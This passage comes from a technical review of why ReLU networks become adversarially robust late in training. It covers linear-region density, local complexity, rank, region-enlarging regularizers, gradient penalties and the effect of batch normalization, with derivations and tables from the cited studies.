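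The MNIST network began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps. With batches of 200 images, this is 2,000 passes through the training set. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 also began to improve after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 its accuracy under attack almost equalled its ordinary test accuracy.

The neighbourhood count went through three phases:

1. It fell from its initial value. This phase depends on the initialization, and it did not occur in MNIST networks whose initial weights were eight times larger than usual.
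2. It rose around training and test points, generally until the network fitted its training data.
3. It fell again, and accuracy under attack rose during this second fall.

The first fall did not make the networks robust, so a falling count is not enough to predict robustness.

### Boundaries that gather between the classes

The second fall also occurred around random points in the input space. To find where the boundaries had gone, Humayun and colleagues used *SplineCam* to map them exactly on the plane through three MNIST training images. Late in training, the region boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and the three images lay in large regions. They call this region migration.

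Linear regions were much denser near the decision boundary than farther away. In a network whose initial weights were scaled up eightfold, two areas near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions at step 95,381, while two areas of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Neurons in deeper layers contributed more to this concentration than neurons in early layers. The function was also steepest around the decision boundary.

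This resembles the ideal robust classifier of Hein and Andriushchenko, although a map of a single plane cannot show whether the transitions are far enough from the images.

The same network gained robustness in repeated bursts, and at each peak the regions were especially concentrated around the decision boundary. Several matching peaks are better evidence of a connection than one shared trend. Humayun and colleagues attribute delayed robustness to region migration, but acknowledge that they don't know why region boundaries first gather around the training data and later move away.

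### What brings the change forward or delays it

Humayun and colleagues varied the training setup and summarized the effect on delayed robustness:

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | Transformer, Shakespeare | Earlier |
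| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalization added | ResNet18 and convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

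The entries for the width, depth and weight decay of the MNIST networks rest on plots of the neighbourhood count alone. Humayun and colleagues infer when robustness appears from when the count falls, so these entries are not independent evidence that a falling count and robustness go together. They did measure accuracy under attack for different numbers of correctly labelled training images, and it rose earlier with more data.

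The entry for weight decay is the least certain. The table lists it as delaying robustness, but according to the main text it can bring region migration forward or delay it, depending on its strength. The appendix adds that stronger weight decay can remove the second fall around training points. The paper also describes the network inconsistently, as a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the text and a fully connected one on MNIST in the table.

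Patel and Montúfar found the opposite in networks with one hidden layer, where LC seemed to drop earlier under stronger weight decay. This agrees with the theory of Lyu and colleagues, in which the time before the late transition is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. However, most of the networks that Humayun and colleagues trained had no weight decay and still went through the second fall, so weight decay may affect the timing of the fall but is not necessary for it.

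### Local complexity and rank falling together

To compare LC with local rank, Patel and Montúfar trained networks with four layers of 200 neurons to predict a two-dimensional Gaussian vector from a 100-dimensional one. Both quantities dropped suddenly late in training. Over six runs, each with a different random relation between inputs and outputs, the correlation between LC and local rank was 0.852 at layer 2, 0.957 at layer 3 and 0.985 at layer 4.

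The task favours low rank because the best prediction for jointly Gaussian variables is a linear function of the input, and with two outputs it depends on at most two of the 100 input directions. A network can discard the rest and still solve the task well. Image classification has no such simple solution, so the same close relation need not hold there.

Two quantities that both fall during training can be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. For example, if one falls linearly and the other falls exponentially to 5% of its starting value, their correlation is 0.94. Repeating the run does not remove this problem, because training produces the same trends each time. A shared sudden drop is more informative than a shared slow decline, but it could still have a common cause. For instance, smaller weights can lower LC at a fixed noise level and push singular values below the threshold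 of the approximate rank, without moving any boundary or eliminating any direction.

One could reduce the problem by correlating the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the values themselves. A better test would be to change the rank directly while holding the size of the gradients constant, and measure whether local complexity changes.

On MNIST, Patel and Montúfar saw local rank follow a more complicated course in a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons, though its late drop roughly coincided with the second fall in LC and with the rise in robustness. For a network with a single hidden layer of 5,000 neurons, they also plotted the weight vectors in two dimensions. The vectors were more clustered after a million steps than after 494, which suggests that the network had left the lazy regime by the time LC fell.

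### Total variation can rise as robustness improves

Patel and Montúfar tracked LC, TV and adversarial accuracy in networks with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. When the initial weights were twice the standard size, LC and TV both fell late in training while adversarial accuracy rose, as their theory suggests. With standard and tripled initial weights, adversarial accuracy again rose as LC fell, but at the standard scale TV could rise at the same time.

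A single training run can count against a proposed mechanism, though it cannot prove one. If a network becomes harder to attack while its average slope increases, a fall in average slope cannot be the reason. Something else would have to explain the link between LC and robustness in that network.

Robustness probably depends on the slope relative to the margin. If the average gradient length doubles while the margins grow fourfold, TV doubles, but a typical attack has to move about twice as far. Patel and Montúfar did not divide by the margin, so we cannot tell from their curves whether this happened or the function really became more sensitive.

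They checked whether the rise in TV violates their Theorem 7. They divided TV by an estimate of the largest Lipschitz constant in the theorem and multiplied the quotient by the theorem's other factors. This rescaled TV fell with LC even as TV itself rose, and eight repetitions gave similar curves. This fits their explanation that TV rises because the Lipschitz constants grow.

This check is weak, because the norm of a product of weight matrices only estimates the Lipschitz constant. With the chosen $\eta=1$, the lower bound on LC is also practically zero if the noise is as small as in the map of the rabbit network, so almost any network would satisfy it. The curves are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that it limits TV in practice.

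Fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette showed some evidence of the same late fall in LC and rise in robustness. Patel and Montúfar call these results limited because such networks classify the images relatively poorly and because estimating LC for high-dimensional inputs takes a lot of memory and computation.

### Final local complexity under different weight decay

Comparing separate runs with different settings avoids the problem of shared trends over time. Patel and Montúfar did this for weight decay, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons trained on part of MNIST. Stronger weight decay generally led to lower LC at the end of training. In a linear fit, the bound in Corollary 10, which is proportional to $\ln(1/\lambda)$, accounted for 70% of the variation in final LC between runs ($R^2 = 0.70$).

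Since the experimenters chose the weight decay, this is good evidence that it lowers LC in these networks, but not evidence for the particular formula. For a network with one hidden layer, the corrected bound grows with the square root of $\ln(1/\lambda)$. If the weight decay strengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$, the original and corrected predictors have a correlation of 0.996, which is too high to distinguish them with a noisy fit.

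Smaller weights alone can lower LC, so the result also does not show that boundaries moved away from the data. Measuring the neighbourhood count in the same networks would help separate the two effects.

### Attacks stronger than PGD

PGD could overstate robustness in this phase of training, because growing scores shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Once the score of the correct class leads by about 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero and PGD's steps no longer change the input. A rise in PGD accuracy could therefore come from growing scores even if the decision boundary does not move.

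*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) checks for such gradient masking by comparing PGD with three other attacks. FAB searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. APGD-DLR follows the gradient of a loss that stays the same when all scores grow by a common factor, which avoids the rounding problem. Square tries random changes and needs no gradients. A network that withstands PGD but not these attacks is probably masking its gradients. The paper found this pattern in networks trained with GAIR-AT.

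AutoAttack combines these three attacks with a fourth that follows the ordinary loss, and an input counts as safe only if every attack fails. Humayun and colleagues report in an appendix that accuracy under AutoAttack also increased late in training, so delayed robustness is probably not just a failure of PGD, although the gain under PGD may still be larger than the real one.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack to track robustness during training in a wider range of networks. Accuracy under attack rose as the neighbourhood count fell in a residual fully connected network trained on MNIST, a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, and the Pythia language models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The change came at an earlier fraction of training in Pythia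 than in the small networks. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that Pythia's much larger training set explains this, which fits the earlier finding that delayed robustness appears sooner with more data.

The perturbations in these tests were small, at most 0.03 per pixel on MNIST, 0.01 for the Shakespeare transformer and 0.001 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The attack on the language models altered the vectors that represent each piece of text inside the network. Someone who can only type text cannot make such changes, so these results do not show that the models resist adversarial prompts.

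AutoAttack is not conclusive either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports extreme gradient masking in networks with an added front end that is fully differentiable, where masking is not usually expected, and notes that few researchers have studied AutoAttack's weaknesses. A certified minimum distance to the decision boundary, computed at checkpoints before and after the second fall, would not depend on any particular attack.

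### A possible common cause inside the network

Fahradyan and colleagues trace the late fall in the neighbourhood count to massive activations, a handful of hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. In a layer with weights $w_i$ and thresholds $b_i$, the distance from a hidden vector $h$ to the switching surface of neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{|w_i\cdot h-b_i|}{\|w_i\|}.$$

If one entry of $h$ becomes very large and the neuron's weight on it is large enough, the distance between the data and the neuron's boundary grows. Residual networks pass the large entry from layer to layer, so it can move the data away from boundaries throughout the network.

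Setting the four largest activations of the trained Shakespeare transformer to zero raised the neighbourhood count from 11.7 to 43.1 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations had almost no effect on either measure. Zeroing the largest activations changed two other transformers in the same direction.

This is stronger evidence than a shared trend because the change in the network came first. However, the same operation lowered the transformer's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%. It damaged the network in general, so something other than the additional boundaries could have caused the loss of robustness.

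Massive activations also explain low region density more directly than they explain robustness. An activation that is large but nearly the same for every input acts like a bias, so it moves the thresholds away from the data without changing the slope, as in the earlier example $5\max(0,x+100)$. In transformers, normalization layers divide hidden values by the overall size of the vector, so one huge entry weakens the response to all the others. This could reduce both the gradient and the number of nearby boundaries, without either causing the other. The theory of Fahradyan and colleagues does not cover normalization.

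### Fewer regions without a test of robustness

Training without labels can also lead to low region density. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which are trained to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. SimCLR and MoCo also push representations of different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. After 100 training passes over the data, Muthivhi and van Zyl used *SplineCam* to count the regions in a plane through three images.

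| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

The self-supervised networks had fewer regions, but they were also less accurate, so it is fairer to compare networks at nearly equal accuracy. On MNIST, a network trained with labels and a contrastive loss had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7% accuracy, while SimCLR had 4,297 at nearly the same accuracy.

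The region counts also changed differently during training. In the self-supervised networks, they fell early, then grew steadily for SimCLR and MoCo but rose slightly and slowly declined for SimSiam and BYOL. For the supervised networks, the paper's text describes a rapid rise followed by a slow decrease from about the 20th pass, but a figure caption describes a slight decrease followed by a rapid rise. It is therefore unclear whether the supervised networks went through the phases that Humayun and colleagues observed.

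A further experiment shows why a low region count is not desirable in itself. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed the part of SimSiam that keeps it from giving every image the same representation. Within about 150 steps, only 5% of the initial regions remained, well before the representations visibly collapsed. A network that maps all inputs to one point has no boundaries and no adversarial examples, but is useless as a classifier. Muthivhi and van Zyl did not attack any of their networks, so their results do not show whether the self-supervised ones are more robust.

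According to Patel and Montúfar, Cohan and co-authors (2022) found that region density decreases during training in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions by trial and error. Cohan and co-authors measured density along trajectories, the sequences of states that the network encounters. Unlike density on a fixed dataset, density along trajectories can fall even if no boundary has moved, because the network visits different states as it learns.

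### Robustness that appears early and fades

Some forms of robustness instead decline during training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. In the first layers of a ResNet-18, the features of clean and corrupted images were most alike early in training and grew less alike as training continued. In deeper layers, this similarity did not decline steadily.

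Freezing these layers early preserved some of the benefit. In a larger network, ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. These results mean that longer training does not improve every kind of robustness. They do not contradict delayed robustness, because Yang and colleagues did not measure region density, and a network can resist random noise but remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work on robust overfitting, in which adversarial robustness itself peaks early in training and then declines.

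### Neural collapse without robustness

Patel and Montúfar interpret neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class converge to a single point, as a sign that the function is flat around the data. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how far this flatness extends. They trained VGG networks and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well after training error reached zero, and then attacked them with ten-step PGD that changed each pixel by at most 8/255.

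The attacks could reduce accuracy to 0%. When Su and colleagues aimed an attack at a particular class, the features of the altered image moved almost exactly to the point where that class's features had collapsed. The network therefore gave nearly identical features to all images of a class, but a tiny change to each image could change its features completely.

These networks also show that long training alone is not sufficient for delayed robustness. With batches of 128 images, 400 passes over CIFAR-10 come to about 156,000 steps, not far short of the 200,000 after which Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 was almost as accurate under attack as without it. The limit of 8/255, or 0.031, is also close to the smallest they used. Batch normalization is a likely reason for the difference, since a standard ResNet18 of this type includes it and Humayun and colleagues removed it. The two groups also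 used different optimizers and learning-rate schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Neural collapse can also occur in robust networks. Su and colleagues found it in networks trained on adversarial examples, where clean and attacked images of the same class converged to the same point. TRADES, another training method for robustness, produced much less collapse while fitting the training data equally well. In the vulnerable networks, the early layers retained useful information under attack. A simple rule that assigned each image to the class with the nearest average in an early layer correctly classified many of the adversarial examples that the full network got wrong.

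## Experiments that change the regions, the gradients or the rank

Region density, gradient size and rank often fall together during training, so observing them does not show which of them makes a network robust. Experiments that deliberately change one of them can help separate the causes. Enlarging the linear regions around training points makes robustness much easier to prove, but it makes networks measurably harder to attack only in some cases. Penalizing large gradients improved robustness and made grokking happen earlier in several small experiments. There is less evidence about rank, and batch normalization changes too many things at once to isolate the cause. The small worked examples are new calculations.

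### A certificate from the nearest region boundary

A classifier is affine inside a linear region, so a simple formula gives the distance at which its decision would change there. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turn this into a certificate. Suppose the classifier gives class $j$ the score $f_j$ and chooses class $c$ at the input $x$. They compute two distances:

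$$d_B=\min_i\frac{|z_i(x)-b_i|}{\|\nabla z_i(x)\|},\qquad d_D=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|}.$$

The first is the distance from $x$ to the nearest region boundary set by any hidden neuron. The second is the distance from $x$ at which the decision would change if the affine function around $x$ applied everywhere.

If $d_B$ is smaller, the classifier stays affine and keeps its decision up to that distance, so no adversarial example lies closer than $d_B$. If $d_D$ is smaller, the decision changes within the same region, where the classifier still equals the affine function, so $d_D$ is exactly the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The margin-based certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko gives the same number when its radius is $d_B$.

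The classifier from the first section computes $f=2x_1-3x_2-0.2$ around $(0.5,0.2)$. At this input, $f=0.2$ and the gradient has length $\sqrt{13}$, so $d_D\approx0.055$. Suppose another neuron is off at this input and switches on when $3x_1+4x_2$ exceeds 2.4. The sum is 2.3 at the input and its gradient has length 5, so the certificate is $d_B=0.1/5=0.02$. If the threshold moves to 2.8, $d_B$ rises to 0.1, which exceeds $d_D$, so the smallest adversarial perturbation is exactly $d_D\approx0.055$.

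With the threshold at 2.4, the true distance to a decision change depends on the neuron's output weight. If the weight is $-10$, the output drops so steeply beyond the boundary that the decision changes at a distance of 0.023, whereas if the weight is positive, the distance is 0.055. The certificate must hold in the worse case because it uses no information about the next region.

This guarantee depends on region density, because at most a share of about $2r\cdot\mathrm{LC}$ of the data points lie within $r$ of a region boundary. A low local complexity (LC) therefore guarantees a large $d_B$ for most of them. But LC must be very low for the bound to be useful. At a boundary density of 1,200, which corresponds to a neighbourhood count of about 1 at the usual settings, the bound guarantees only that 90% of data points are at least 0.00004 from a boundary. Croce and colleagues wanted to certify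 perturbations of length 0.3 on MNIST. They found that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees, so they changed the training.

### Training for larger regions

Their maximum margin regularizer (MMR) adds a penalty for every training point that is too close to either kind of boundary:

$$\max\Big(0,1-\frac{d_B}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,1-\frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

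The constants $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are the target distances, and $d_D$ is negative if the network misclassifies the point. With both constants at 0.1, the penalty in the example above is $0.8+0.45=1.25$ when the neuron's threshold is 2.4. When the threshold is 2.8, the first term is zero and the penalty is 0.45. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over several of the nearest boundaries, so that each update moves more of them, and gradually reduce how many they include during training.

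The table shows results for small convolutional networks whose inputs an attacker may change by at most 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. "Attacked" is the error that the strongest available attacks achieved, and "certified" is an upper limit on the error any attack can cause. The true worst-case error lies between them.

| Training | MNIST: clean | Attacked | Certified | CIFAR-10: clean | Attacked | Certified |
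|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74.0% | 100% | 24.6% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.8% | 3.0% | 100% | 27.0% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 38.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| MMR | 1.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| MMR and adversarial examples | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

These figures from 2018 no longer show what robust training can achieve, but comparing the rows is still useful. MMR made the networks provably more robust than ordinary training did, since its certified error is below the ordinary network's attacked error on both datasets. Yet networks trained only on adversarial examples resisted the attacks better than networks trained with MMR alone, even though almost nothing could be proved about their robustness. So large regions around the data may not be necessary for resisting attacks.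 The adversarially trained MNIST network had an error of 3.0% under attack but a certified error of 100%, so its true robustness remains unclear.

### What the region term adds

MMR pushes away both the region boundaries and the decision boundary, so its success does not show which of them matters. Croce and colleagues therefore trained more networks with only the decision-boundary term. For each network, they computed lower and upper bounds on the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The table gives these bounds for fully connected networks with one or ten hidden layers.

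| Data | Hidden layers | Both terms | Decision-boundary term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69 to 1.69 | 0.35 to 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48 to 1.48 | 0.20 to 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 to 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68 to 1.18 | 0.13 to 1.15 |

The region term raised the lower bound in every comparison. The upper bounds, which come from attacks, show no clear advantage for either version, and Croce and colleagues conclude only that the region term is needed for good lower bounds. The traffic-sign results support the stronger conclusion that networks trained for larger regions were more robust on average, because the whole range between the bounds for the full penalty lies above the range for the partial one. In the other four comparisons the ranges overlap,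 so the true order is unknown.

A plausible reason for the improvement is that $d_D$ equals the distance to the real decision boundary only if no region boundary comes first. In the small example with an output weight of $-10$, $d_D$ is 0.055 but the decision changes at 0.023, so training that increases $d_D$ increases the distance to a point where the network has no decision boundary. Once the region is large enough to include that point, the same training step moves the real decision boundary.

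Of the work in this literature, this experiment comes closest to testing region size directly, but it does not isolate region size, because a network can increase $d_B$ either by moving thresholds away from the data or by shrinking the gradients of its hidden neurons. The main results include pictures of the larger regions but no gradient norms or ranks, so they do not show which of these happened.

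Large regions also make it possible to compare the perturbations that attacks find with the smallest ones that exist. For one traffic-sign network, $d_D$ was at most $d_B$ for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, so their smallest successful perturbations could be computed exactly. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, returned one at least 10% longer than the minimum for 18.5% of the test images, and 235% longer in the worst case. On MNIST, $d_D$ was at most $d_B$ for no more than 0.2% of images, so how often the exact method works depends heavily on the data.

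### Robust training and stable neurons

Larger regions also help general verification programs. These programs must consider both states of every neuron that an allowed perturbation might switch on or off, and each such neuron can double the number of combinations. Croce and colleagues gave one program up to two minutes for each of 1,000 MNIST images. On an ordinary network, it took almost 2,000 minutes and certified 1% of the images. On networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

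Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, examined networks trained by different robust methods and proved that in all of them a significant share of the neurons stays on or stays off under every permitted perturbation. In one network, the number of neurons without such a proof rose abruptly once the perturbation exceeded 0.1 per pixel, the limit for which the network had been trained. Robust training can therefore move region boundaries beyond the range of permitted perturbations, so a correlation between large regions and robustness does not show that the large regions caused the robustness.

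*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) enlarges regions to make explanations of a network's predictions more stable. People often use the input gradient to explain which parts of an input influenced a prediction, but this explanation is of little use if a tiny change to the input alters the gradient. The method identifies a region around a point where the gradient is provably stable, then trains the network to expand that region. A relaxation of the problem makes this feasible for residual and recurrent networks. A stable gradient can still be large, as in the earlier function $5\max(0,x+100)$, so this goal differs from adversarial robustness.

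### Linear behaviour with many boundaries

Humayun and colleagues, citing work by Qin and co-authors (2019) on local linearization, describe large linear regions around the training data as a precursor of robustness. A network can also behave almost linearly while having many small regions. For an attacker who can change the input by at most $\epsilon$, the largest departure from linear behaviour is

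$$g(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla f(x)\big|,$$

where $f$ can be the network's output or its loss. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|+g(x).$$

A training penalty can target either term on the right, but each penalty misses some changes in the output that the other responds to. In the earlier example of gradient masking, the gradient at the data point is zero but $g=2$ for $\epsilon=0.1$, so only a penalty on $g$ would respond to the nearby drop in the output. For $5\max(0,x+100)$ with data between 0 and 1, $g$ is zero and the whole change comes from the gradient, so only a penalty on the gradient would respond.

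Neither term counts boundaries. Suppose 100 breakpoints are evenly spaced between $x=0$ and $x=0.1$, and each raises the slope by 0.01. The density is 1,000 breakpoints per unit length, but $g$ at $x=0$ is only about 0.05. The function with the steep drop has two breakpoints in the same interval and a $g$ of 2. Experiments that penalize nonlinearity therefore test how much the slope changes around the data, which can be small even where region density is high. Gamba and colleagues likewise found that region density is a poor guide to how nonlinear a network is.

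### Penalizing the gradient

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, change the gradients directly. They add to the training loss the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class scores at the training points, and call this method GrokAlign. Their theory concerns the direction of the gradients as well as their size. A network is Jacobian-aligned at an input $x$ if

$$J(x)=c\,x^\top$$

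for some vector $c$, so the gradient of every class score is a multiple of the input itself.

In ReLU networks without biases, which Walker and colleagues mostly study, there is a simple explanation for why a norm penalty leads to alignment. The output of such a network is $f(x)=J(x)\,x$. Each row of $J$ has a part parallel to $x$ and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part adds to the norm but contributes nothing to the output at $x$, so removing it lowers the penalty without affecting the fit. The remaining part has the form $c\,x^\top$. This argument assumes that training can set the Jacobian freely at each training point, which is only approximately possible in a real network.

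Walker and colleagues state the result for a fixed limit $\|J\|_F^2\le\alpha$ instead of a penalty. For squared error, this version holds only if the limit is tight. Suppose an input has length 10, the target score is 1 and $\alpha=0.04$. The solution in their proof gives a score of 2, although the limit allows a score of exactly 1, even with a Jacobian that is not aligned. Using a penalty avoids this problem because the unaligned part of the Jacobian always increases the penalty.

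### Alignment, rank and distance

A second theorem connects alignment with robustness. If the Jacobian has rank one and the affine function on the region has no constant term, then among all such functions the aligned one is the most robust to Euclidean perturbations. This follows from a formula that does not need the assumption about rank. In a network without biases, the distance at which class $j$ would overtake class $c$, if the current affine function applied everywhere, is

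$$\|x\|\cos\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $x$ and the gradient of $f_c-f_j$. The distance is greatest when the two point in the same direction.

Low rank on its own gives no such guarantee. At the input $(1,0)$, the Jacobian

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.3\\0&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 2, and the decision changes at a distance of 0.96. A rank-one Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of $(0.1,0.995)$ changes its decision at 0.1. The orthogonal dataset in the section on training theory shows the same thing for hidden layers. The averaging network had the lower rank but was easier to attack than the network with one neuron per example. Its gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with each example, compared with 1 for the other network, so alignment orders the two correctly.

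But the theorem only describes the affine function on one region. Suppose $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ belong to different classes. The affine function around each can be perfectly aligned, which suggests a robust distance of 1. The two inputs are only 0.63 apart, however, so no classifier can be robust beyond 0.32 at both. The affine function has to change somewhere between them. Aligned gradients therefore increase $d_D$, but the distance to the nearest region boundary, $d_B$, still limits the robustness one can certify.

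### What the gradient penalty did

Walker and colleagues tested the penalty on a convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, and attacked it using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255 per coordinate. With weight decay alone, robustness declined during training and the gradients did not align. With the penalty, alignment and robustness both rose, while the Jacobian's effective rank came close to one. They trained the network with squared error and fixed target scores, so scaling down all its outputs to lower the penalty would have worsened its fit to the training data. This makes the result more convincing than a fall in gradient size under cross-entropy loss would be.

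Walker and colleagues also studied delayed generalization on MNIST, starting from unusually large weights. Across ten initializations with cross-entropy loss, networks trained with GrokAlign needed on average 7.56 times fewer steps to reach 85% test accuracy. Computing time fell by a somewhat smaller factor, 6.31 according to the text and 6.41 according to the table. With squared error, the number of steps fell by a factor of only 1.69. When Walker and colleagues reversed the penalty to keep the Jacobian norm high, the network did not generalize. The opposite effects of lowering the norm and keeping it high are good evidence that it influences grokking in this setup. However, these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not adversarial ones.

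The penalty did not speed up a small transformer learning modular addition until Walker and colleagues froze the layers that convert numbers into vectors and back. They suggest that the penalty favours a solution that sorts inputs into classes, while the transformer normally learns an algorithm for the sum.

Networks can also become robust without well-aligned gradients. On MNIST, training on perturbed inputs left gradients about as poorly aligned as the baseline's, with cosines reaching about 0.27, compared with about 0.5 to 0.7 in absolute value under GrokAlign. Such training usually makes networks robust, and if it did so here, it worked by some means other than alignment.

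Walker and colleagues measured two possible causes, the Jacobian's rank and alignment, and used the length of the summed gradients of all class scores as a proxy for a third, the Jacobian's norm. They mapped the linear regions around a few training points and found that the regions there became larger, but they did not count them. The gradient penalty may therefore have also lowered region density, which could be part of the explanation.

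### Changing robustness at constant rank

One of their experiments comes close to separating rank from the other causes. Each input has 40,000 coordinates. The first two are $1$ or $-1$, and their product determines the label. The rest are noise of size 0.05. The network has a single output, so its Jacobian with respect to the input has rank one throughout training. Under weight decay, the network first memorized 400 examples, then generalized, and only later became robust to random changes in the noise coordinates. With the gradient penalty, it became robust much earlier.

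The rank of the output's Jacobian therefore cannot explain the improvement. Patel and Montúfar's local rank concerns hidden layers and could still have changed. The perturbations were also random, which is a weaker test than an adversarial attack.

The experiment also shows a problem with using alignment as a goal. The noise coordinates have a combined length of about 10 and the two useful coordinates have a combined length of 1.41, so the gradient of a network that ignores the noise can have a cosine of at most 0.14 with a training input. A perfectly aligned network would respond mostly to the noise in its training examples, which would mean memorizing them. Some increase in alignment may still accompany useful learning here.

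One could test rank directly by penalizing the small singular values of a hidden layer while holding its Frobenius norm and the output margins constant. If robustness rose, rank would have an effect of its own, even though Theorem 5 gives no reason to expect fewer boundaries in this case.

### Batch normalization puts boundaries among the data

Batch normalization is the only intervention in this group that raises region density. During training, it subtracts the current batch's average from each neuron's pre-activation, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. When Humayun and colleagues added it to the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the network lost its late robustness, its neighbourhood count was higher, and the initial fall in that count disappeared. The count still fell eventually, but by less than it had without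 batch normalization. In a batch-normalized ResNet18 on the full ImageNet dataset, the count kept rising throughout training.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, describe exactly where the boundaries go. For a ReLU neuron with weight vector $w$, the distance from the batch's centre to the neuron's switching surface, measured in the layer's input space, is

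$$\left|\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right|\cdot s_w,$$

apart from a small constant added for numerical stability. Here $s_w$ is the standard deviation of the batch in the direction of $w$. The neuron's original bias drops out. With one input and a batch of 4, 5 and 6, the standard deviation is 0.82. At the usual starting values $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the breakpoint is at 5 whatever the bias. With a positive weight, a learned shift of $\beta=0.5$ moves it to 4.59. Without normalization, a large enough bias can move the breakpoint as far from the data as one likes.

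Qi and colleagues measured the effect by training matched networks with two inputs and counting every region in a square around the data's centre. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the average number of regions rose from 2,238 to 6,552 on one dataset, from 3,968 to 6,784 on another and from 2,953 to 5,830 on a third. In deeper networks, it rose by a factor of 5 to 15.

Most of the additional regions in the one-layer networks came from boundaries crossing inside the square. When no three lines meet at a point, the number of regions is one, plus the number of lines that enter the square, plus the number of crossings inside it. On the first dataset, at most 128 of the 4,314 extra regions could come from additional lines. The 2,238 regions without normalization already require about 67 lines, so normalization increased the number of lines by at most a factor of 1.9, while the number of regions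 rose by a factor of 2.9. LC measures boundary length and ignores crossings, so it may have risen much less than the region count.

### Does the mechanism explain the missing robustness?

Humayun and colleagues explain their result with a theorem that batch normalization places boundaries as close to the training data as possible in the least-squares sense. For a fixed weight vector and no learned shift, it minimizes the average squared distance from the batch to the switching surface. This does not always put boundaries near individual data points. If half the data are at $-1$ and half at $1$, least squares places the breakpoint at 0, which is 1 away from every point. A breakpoint at 1 would lie exactly on half the data but double the average squared distance.

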